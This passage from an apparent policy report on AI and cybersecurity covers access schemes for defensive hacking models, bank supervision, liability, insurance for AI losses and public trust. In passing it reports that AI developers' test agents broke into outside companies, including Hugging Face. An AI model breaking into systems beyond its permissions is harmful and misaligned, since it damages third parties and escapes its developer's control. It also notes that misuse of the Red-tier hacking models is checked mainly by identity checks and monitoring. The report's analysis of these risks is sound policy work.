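Under a closed list, a developer gives a model only to organisations it has picked. Glasswing began this way and grew from about 50 members to about 200 by June, including power, healthcare and communications companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues name 14 countries that gained members in that expansion. They are India and 13 rich countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

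Giving access to a short list of firms also protects firms that are not on it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a plumbing firm outside Glasswing gets the patch too. But the list does not help that firm fix its own badly configured server. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from restricted access, and warns that security could become a barrier to entry that leaves large companies with more of the market.

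Under a tiered system, anyone can apply, and people who pass stricter checks get models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched to this system in October, opening three tiers and moving Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic requires applicants to have a paid plan, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, and Red adds models trained for hacking tasks. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its normal safeguards and 2 percent in the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent in the Red tier (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*). Safety in the Red tier therefore depends almost entirely on identity checks,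 monitoring and the user's legal promises. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks.

Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, ten times as many as Glasswing had in June, but Britain alone has 1.4 million firms with employees. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water companies, electricity networks, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security, starting in the United States and later extending to partner countries. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. A water company that comes to rely on the tools will then need another way to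 pay for them. Anthropic's similar programme for American state and local governments is worth up to $15 million, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

A firm with no security staff can't do much with a powerful model, even a free one. Surnow therefore suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan customers' networks and send them a list of flaws, without giving them access to the model. Security companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Sophos already do something similar, using Daybreak's models to protect their customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

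Scanning would not always pay for itself. An average British firm with employees loses about £1,700 a year to attacks, according to the survey-based estimate. A scan costing £500 a year would have to prevent nearly 30 percent of that loss to break even, which is unlikely for a firm whose losses come mostly from phishing. Thousands of firms would also depend on the same scanning company, and its list of their unrepaired flaws would make it an attractive target.

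General release gives everyone access to the model. Developers usually add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but these also hinder defenders. Surnow reports that prominent researchers have complained that the restrictions make public models nearly useless for security work. Releasing the weights removes these restrictions for both defenders and criminals.

| Method | Risk of misuse | Cover for small firms | Cover for other countries |
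|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | lowest, though members' contractors can leak access | mostly through patches to shared software | only where the developer picks members |
| Verified tiers | moderate, and highest in the least restricted tier | firms with security staff and a budget | wide, unless a government cuts it off |
| Scanning as a service | low, if the scanning company is secure | best, if someone subsidises it | good where local security firms take part |
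| General release with safeguards | moderate, since some harmful requests get through | wide, but weak for advanced work | wide, unless a government cuts it off |
| Release of the weights | highest | wide, but only for firms with skilled staff | widest, and nobody can withdraw it |

A sensible approach would limit defensive tools to a closed list of users for the first weeks, while the makers of widely used software repair their products, and then move to verified tiers for security professionals and subsidised scanning for small firms. The closed list should not last long, because open-weight models are only months behind. Its members should also have to share what they learn. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Australian banking supervisor has so far only encouraged this.

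The companies behind these programmes can also lose permission to serve governments outside the United States, as happened in June. Most of the large technology companies that could use the best models to protect European banks are based outside the EU too, and the ECB sees this dependence as a problem, according to CNA.

### What investors thought

Shares in several security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues measured the fall over about a week, after adjusting for movements in the wider technology market. The fall was surprising, since more dangerous attacks should increase demand for protection. Many observers thought investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation, in which firms need fewer of these products because AI strengthens their own security teams.

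The shares later recovered. According to Surnow, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Fortinet all rose in the months after the announcement, as did an index of security companies. Surnow does not compare these rises with the wider market, so the companies may have lagged behind other technology shares. Even so, the first week's fall is poor evidence that AI will replace security companies. Several of them now sell access to the new models as part of their services, and by October some were turning victims away.

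### What supervisors have demanded

On 7 July 2026 the ECB told the large banks it supervises to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks by 31 October. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked for named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. In the short term, banks had to patch faster, improve monitoring and check their suppliers, starting with systems exposed to the internet. Longer-term measures included replacing old technology and practising recovery. The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

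Supervision takes up the time of the people who do this work. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel a yearly questionnaire on technology risk. The ECB postponed the questionnaire from September to February 2027 and said it would consider other changes case by case. This was a reasonable compromise, because delaying a questionnaire is less risky than delaying an inspection or simulated attack that may reveal a weakness the bank has missed.

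The ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and technology weaknesses at most banks, which is a reason to keep inspecting them. Only 12 percent of its new corrective measures concerned operational risk, the category that includes cyberattacks, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). Banks also have older findings to address, and the ECB plans more inspections and simulated attacks from 2027.

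Other authorities have taken a similar approach. In September, Crisanto and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute reviewed what supervisors in 11 jurisdictions had published, and found that most of the guidance told firms to carry out existing rules faster and that supervisors had not written new ones for AI. Germany has created a unit for short, targeted technology inspections, while Hong Kong and Singapore have set up task forces where banks and officials share information about threats. The review covers what supervisors asked for, so it can't show whether banks complied.

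Applying existing rules faster makes sense for a bank's own systems, but it does not solve the problem of the haulier and the wholesaler. A bank can meet every deadline for installing patches even if nobody pays to find flaws in the free software it uses. The American response comes closer to addressing this gap. A 2026 executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates finding, checking and patching flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gave eligible operators, including banks, wider access to the government's own security tools.

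### Does the US framework work as licensing?

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework that lets the US government examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. The June export controls on Anthropic's models support this view, as does OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

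The objection is largely right. A developer may legally refuse an early examination, but it knows the government can restrict the model anyway. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Surnow makes a related complaint about the June controls, which the government imposed abruptly and without clearly explaining its criteria. But the framework's 30 days of testing could give software makers time to repair the flaws a new model finds. The government could keep that benefit and publish the rules it uses to decide.

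### Who should be liable?

In the United States, the hacked organisation usually pays. After a 2017 data breach, the credit company Equifax agreed to settlements of $575 million to $700 million and had to spend at least $1 billion on security. Several government bodies have sued Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, for failing to protect patients' data. The argument for making the hacked firm pay is that only it can install patches and limit what an intruder reaches. But a firm can take reasonable care and still be attacked through a flaw in someone else's product.

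The maker of the software can often prevent the loss most cheaply. Suppose 500 firms use a payroll program with a flaw that will cost each of them £2,000 on average, or £1 million in total. The maker could remove the flaw for £200,000, but has little reason to do so if its customers bear the losses. Making it liable for those losses would give it a reason, just as liability for unsafe cars gives carmakers a reason to make them safer. But liability would also raise software prices, and it would not suit volunteers who give their programs away.

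American law has no clear precedent for suing software makers over insecure products, according to Surnow. The Biden administration favoured holding the makers responsible, but courts did not hold SolarWinds liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software.

The liability of AI developers is even less settled. They decide who gets a model and which safeguards it has, and nobody else can see every request. Yet a developer often can't tell a criminal from a security tester, so strict liability would push it to refuse legitimate work too. Strict liability would also do little about open-weight models from foreign companies that a court can't reach. Surnow notes that Anthropic faced no legal consequences for the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Surnow compares AI developers to American gun makers, who are generally immune when someone misuses their product but can be liable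 if they knowingly break the rules on sales. That comparison depends on having rules for distributing AI models.

AI developers may also lack a protection that helped earlier internet companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may not protect AI companies as well, because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

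Liability would work best if it fell on whoever could have prevented the loss at the time. A commercial software maker would be liable for a flaw it should have found, until it released a patch. After a reasonable period for testing, a customer that had not installed the patch would be liable for the delay. An AI developer would be liable if it ignored its own access rules or clear signs of misuse. It should also pay when its test agents break into outside companies, as happened in 2026, because no criminal or customer was involved.

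### Why insurers struggle with simultaneous claims

Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing £1 million in a year. It can expect about ten claims, or £10 million, and will pay more than £20 million in only about one year in 600. Now suppose all the firms rely on one cloud company, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that costs each of them £1 million. The expected loss is still £10 million a year, but if the failure happens, the insurer owes £1 billion. If each firm paid an annual premium of £12,000, the insurer would need 83 years to collect that much.

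Real portfolios fall between these cases, but insurers have trouble finding out where because they often don't know which suppliers their customers share. Hitesh Joshi, who runs the Indian reinsurer GIC Re, said this accumulation of risk is hard to assess, partly because one incident can cross borders (Business Standard, 2026). Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with the London School of Economics on a study that found extreme accumulations of cyber risk to be more than private companies can carry (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if the state took over the worst losses, but the arithmetic supports its argument.

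Most cyber losses are uninsured. Boursorama (2026) reports that Munich Re, another large reinsurer, expected insurance to cover nearly half of the damage from natural disasters in 2025 but only a fraction of that share for cyber risks. The article gives no exact share for cyber. Most incidents hit small and medium-sized firms. Households are also poorly covered. In a study that Business Standard cites, 69 percent of respondents wanted personal cyber insurance, but only 4 percent had tried or bought it.

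### Do policies cover AI agents?

Often nobody knows which insurance policy, if any, will pay for an AI loss until someone makes a claim. RAND researchers read the policy documents that American insurers had filed with regulators and found that most insurers had taken no position on AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). The insurer AXA XL has described four cases that could each involve a different policy: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach involving AI, a faulty AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for each.

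Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study summarised in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The study comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so gains if buyers distrust their existing policies. However, its finding agrees with a RAND study by Toyoda and Loh (2026), who compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They found some losses explicitly covered, some excluded, some not addressed and some beyond ordinary private insurance. They worked mainly from what insurers say publicly, so a buyer still has to read the contract to know what is covered.

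When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer has not charged for the risk, and the customer may find that it has no cover. If a caterer's AI agent pays a forged invoice, the insurer might argue that the crime policy covers only payments made by deceived employees. Before buying the policy, the caterer should ask for a written answer on whether it covers that case. Insurance Business reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some insurers, such as CFC, are adding explicit cover for AI. Others are excluding it, and Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that exclusions could discourage firms from using AI at all.

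Explicit cover could also make AI safer. Insurers may base prices on an agent's permissions, human approval and monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?*. The caterer would then get a lower premium for limiting what its agent can pay.

AI developers also struggle to buy enough insurance. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest developers could face legal liabilities of tens of billions of dollars or more, Hindustan Times reports. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million.

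### Should the state cover the worst losses?

Some industry officials want the US government to backstop AI companies' liabilities. That would be hard to justify, because the companies would keep the profits from a risky release while taxpayers paid for part of the losses. Liability would then give companies less reason to be careful.

The case is stronger for a government backstop that covers the victims of a very large attack. Private insurers can't hold enough capital to cover those losses, and the government would probably have to help afterwards anyway. If it agrees on terms beforehand, it can charge a fee and require backups, prompt patching and a register of common suppliers. Where the market offers no cover, Joshi favours pools in which insurers share large risks. The main objection is that firms may spend less on security if they expect a rescue, so each firm should still pay a substantial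 first part of its own loss.

Suppose the hypothetical country with a GDP of $3 trillion suffers the $30 billion attack from the earlier estimate, and insurance covers 10 percent of the damage. Insurers pay the first $1 billion of the $3 billion in claims, and the state pays the other $2 billion. If the yearly chance of such an attack is between 2 and 6 percent, the state should charge insurers at least $40 million to $120 million a year to cover its expected payouts. The victims would still bear $27 billion of the damage, so a backstop would do little for the economy unless many more firms bought insurance.

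## Keeping public trust in AI in line with its security

Most cyber losses are uninsured, so a firm that reads about an attack on someone else's AI system has reason to wonder whether to use one. Such doubts can save the firm money if they are justified, but otherwise they can deprive it of a useful tool.

### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Trust is how secure people believe a system is, trustworthiness is how secure it is, and use is what people do with it. These often don't match. An employee may think an AI tool leaks data but use it every day because the employer chose it, and a nervous customer may refuse to use a well-secured one.

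Suppose two versions of an AI bookkeeping agent are on sale, and each saves a small firm £3,000 a year. Fraud and leaks cost the average user £200 a year with the secure version and £8,000 with the insecure one. On average, a firm that trusts the insecure version and uses it loses a net £5,000 a year, while a firm that avoids the secure version out of distrust misses out on a net gain of £2,800 a year.

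If a publicity campaign persuades 100 more firms to buy each version, it causes £220,000 of net harm a year. If a published security test instead leads 100 firms to switch from the insecure version to the secure one, they gain £780,000. A government should therefore aim for trust that matches each system's security, which for some systems means less trust than people have now.

### From an incident to the news

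The usual worry about public trust is that news of a security incident lowers trust, people and firms put off using AI, and the economy loses what AI would have added. Jurgens describes part of this chain for the World Economic Forum in *AI is supercharging a global cyber fraud crisis*. Jurgens says a single scam email can lead to a data breach, disrupt supply chains and reduce trust in digital systems, but does not test the claim.

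News coverage is a poor guide to how secure AI systems are, since some break-ins go unnoticed and some reports blame AI without evidence. A Reuters columnist in The Jakarta Post called the hacking of supermarket refrigerators a warning of the disruption AI could cause, though there was no sign that the attackers used AI. A shopkeeper who cancelled an AI stock-control system after reading the column would still have refrigerators that could be hacked.

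### What people think of AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five American surveys, all from pollsters that choose respondents at random. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The fifth survey, which the table leaves out, came from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and had 1,320 respondents.

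| Pollster, 2026 | Adults surveyed | What they were choosing between | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Bentley-Gallup, May | 3,270 | AI does more harm or more good, with a middle answer | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives | 55% | 34% |
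| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | AI is bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The wording of the questions affects the size of the gap. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37 percent chose it. Ipsos offered none, which is probably the main reason its positive share is more than four times Pew's. An official who compares Pew's 9 percent from June with Ipsos's 42 percent from October could wrongly conclude that Americans had become more positive about AI over the summer.

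Polls also show concern about the speed of AI development and its extreme risks. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample size as 1,202.

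Opinion of AI differs widely between countries. Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous, and separately whether they make them excited. On average, 50 percent were nervous. In Britain, 62 percent were nervous and 29 percent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* reports that 52 percent were nervous and 64 percent excited in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures total 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of people there must have felt both.

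### How much of the worry is about security

Security ranks high when pollsters list specific dangers. In the October Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 54 percent for rising inequality and 33 percent for human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a similar order from an April Fox News poll, in which 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, roughly eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

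Much of the fear about security is fear of attackers who use AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Refusing to buy an AI booking system doesn't protect a clinic from hackers who use AI. The clinic has good reason to wait only if the system itself might leak patients' records, and the Ipsos question about hacking did not cover that.

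### Did the incidents of 2026 lower trust?

Most of the decline in American opinion of AI came before the year's main incidents. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52 percent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac found a later rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good, from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026 (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). But the March interviews ended two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

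By late September, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Quinnipiac's figure was 53 percent. The two-point difference could easily be chance in samples of this size, so the poll shows no effect from the summer's incidents. The Bentley-Gallup survey in May, however, found that the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent. Gallup (2026) found the largest change among young adults, who had also become more sceptical about jobs, so security may not be the cause.

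The last of these American polls ended on 13 October, eight days before the announcement of PHP2Shell and about two weeks before the Binance theft, so none of them can show how the worst weeks of the autumn affected opinion. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to repeat one of the questions with the same wording.

In *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?*, Schlackl and Pethig (2024) isolated the effect of breach news by randomly dividing 95 American adults into three groups. One group read that their own mobile phone company had suffered a data breach, another read the same about a different company, and the third read nothing. People who read about their own company had a slightly worse attitude to it than those who read nothing, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the company or their intention to switch. Even the difference in attitude is doubtful, because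 the reported spread of the answers is wider than a seven-point scale allows. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

In one experiment, participants judged a breached company much more harshly when they were not its customers. News of a breach could likewise do more damage to trust in an AI system among people who have never used it, because they have no good experience of it to weigh against the news. But the experiment did not measure what non-customers thought of the company before the breach, and some may have avoided it because they already disliked it.

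Distrust may also spread to firms that nobody attacked. Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu (2017) studied 168 American retailers after a large data breach at Target and found that the other retailers' shares also lost value. The fall reflects investors' expectations, which could include higher security spending as well as lost customers.

### What customers do after a breach

Records of customer behaviour show a smaller and shorter reaction to data breaches than people say they would have. In an older survey of people whose data had been exposed, 33 percent said they would shop elsewhere if their favourite retailer suffered a breach, according to SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds*.

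*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examined several breaches in India. After a breach at a food delivery company, digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash, but the gap had disappeared three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) found that a hospitality company's revenue dipped for about two months after the company disclosed that more than 380 million customer records had been exposed.

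In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg (2024) found that users' reactions to a data breach faded quickly even on a dating site for people seeking affairs, where exposure could ruin a marriage. Users searched and sent messages less after the breach, and many more deleted their photos, but there were signs of normal use by the third week.

Customers may also change how they deal with a company without leaving it. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, followed customers of a retailer that sold through several channels. Those whose data had been exposed spent less and moved their purchases to channels the breach had not affected, though the most loyal customers reacted least.

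These studies suggest that a long boycott of AI after a single incident is unlikely, but they followed people who already used the service and could return to it. A company that has not yet bought an AI agent has no habit to return to, and if its board postpones the project, it may not reconsider for a year. The studies also don't show how people react to several incidents within a few months. At a bank, a few days of withdrawals can do lasting damage before depositors' confidence returns.

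### Why people use what they distrust

In November 2025 the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 5 percent had a lot of trust and 45 percent had some. Eighty percent of daily users had at least some trust, compared with 20 percent of people who had never used AI in their personal lives. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a single survey can't show which comes first, and some non-users may have no need for AI.

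Use has grown despite the distrust. In NORC's surveys, the share of adults who had never used AI personally fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, only 27 percent had never used AI at all, yet 76 percent thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. At least 49 percent of adults therefore had used AI but trusted its information no more than some of the time.

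That can be sensible. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft can see whether the answer is any good, and loses little if it isn't. People also judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on everyone else. In the October Ipsos poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, and 42 percent said it was good for society. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern between countries, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future.

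A serious fear may also have little influence on everyday decisions. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### How much output is at stake

Suppose AI adds 1 percent, or $30 billion a year, to the output of the hypothetical country with a GDP of $3 trillion. If an incident cuts AI use by 9 percent, as in the Indian food delivery case, and use recovers steadily over three months, the country loses about $340 million in output. The earlier estimate, which assumed that firms postponed a third of their new AI projects by six months, was a loss of $2.5 billion.

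The gap between the two figures comes mostly from different assumptions about how firms behave, so a finance ministry would learn more from surveying firms than from another opinion poll. It could ask firms that have postponed or cancelled an AI project for their main reason, listing security, accuracy, cost, regulation and lack of need as separate answers. Repeating the survey after a large incident would show whether the share naming security had risen and how long the increase lasted.

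Distrust can also slow AI through politics. In the October Ipsos poll, 66 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country. Security seems to play a small part in that opposition. When Quinnipiac asked about a local data centre in March, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, neither of which better AI security would address.

### What firms and authorities can do

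Disclosing a breach promptly has the clearest benefit, because people can protect themselves only if they know what happened. The retailer's customers could move to safer channels because those channels were separate from the breached one. A company whose AI agent has been compromised should name the affected versions, dates and access keys, and tell customers what to cancel or check. The studies of breaches suggest that most of the damage passes within months, which should ease any fear that such a notice will drive customers away.

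An account given quickly can be wrong or incomplete, as Binance's was. A first notice should therefore separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, and give a date for the next update.

Independent testing has strong public support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI developers required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an outside tester's verdict will probably persuade more people than a developer's own. The poll does not show that publishing test results makes public trust more accurate.

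Compensation helps victims whether or not it restores their trust. Promising it in advance can also indicate how secure a supplier is. Suppose two suppliers, each with 10,000 customers, consider promising to refund losses of £5,000. If one in 1,000 of the first supplier's customers suffers such a loss each year, and one in 100 of the second's, the promise would cost the first £50,000 a year and the second £500,000. The less secure supplier will therefore find the promise hard to match, unless it expects to go bankrupt before paying. Companies also have to decide how much to offer after a breach. In *Strategizing Responses to Data Breaches*, Nikkhah and Grover (2024) argue that companies should keep expensive responses for the breaches that need them, and examine how much responsibility people assign to the company.

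A security label can help buyers who don't read test reports, if insecure products usually fail the test. Suppose 20 of 100 AI agents on sale are insecure. A test passes 90 percent of the secure agents and 30 percent of the insecure ones, so 78 agents get the label and six of those are insecure. Choosing a labelled agent at random, instead of any agent, cuts a buyer's risk of getting an insecure one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If every agent passes, the risk stays at 20 percent, but buyers may take less care because of the label. The label should carry a version number and an expiry date, because an update can change how an agent behaves.

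### When reassurance misleads

Firms can win back trust without making their systems harder to attack. Foster School of Business' *The Dark Side of Big Data* describes research in which customers' feelings of vulnerability hurt companies less if the companies explained how they used data and gave customers control over it. Control can reduce the risk itself, since a thief can't steal data that a customer has withheld. An explanation alone leaves the data as exposed as before, and if it persuades a customer to hand over more, the next breach will do more harm.

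Customers' short memories make this worse. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* points out that a company whose customers will return anyway has little incentive to do more than the minimum after a breach. Supervisors therefore shouldn't take calm customers as a sign that a firm has fixed its security, or rely on lost sales to punish a firm that hasn't.

Authorities that want people to adopt AI can be tempted to say that it is safe, which encourages the use of safe and unsafe systems alike. Advice about particular uses is more helpful. For example, a government could tell small firms that they can let an AI agent draft invoices but should not let it change suppliers' bank details. It could check whether such advice works by asking people how risky they think ten common uses of AI are, and comparing the answers with test results and recorded losses.
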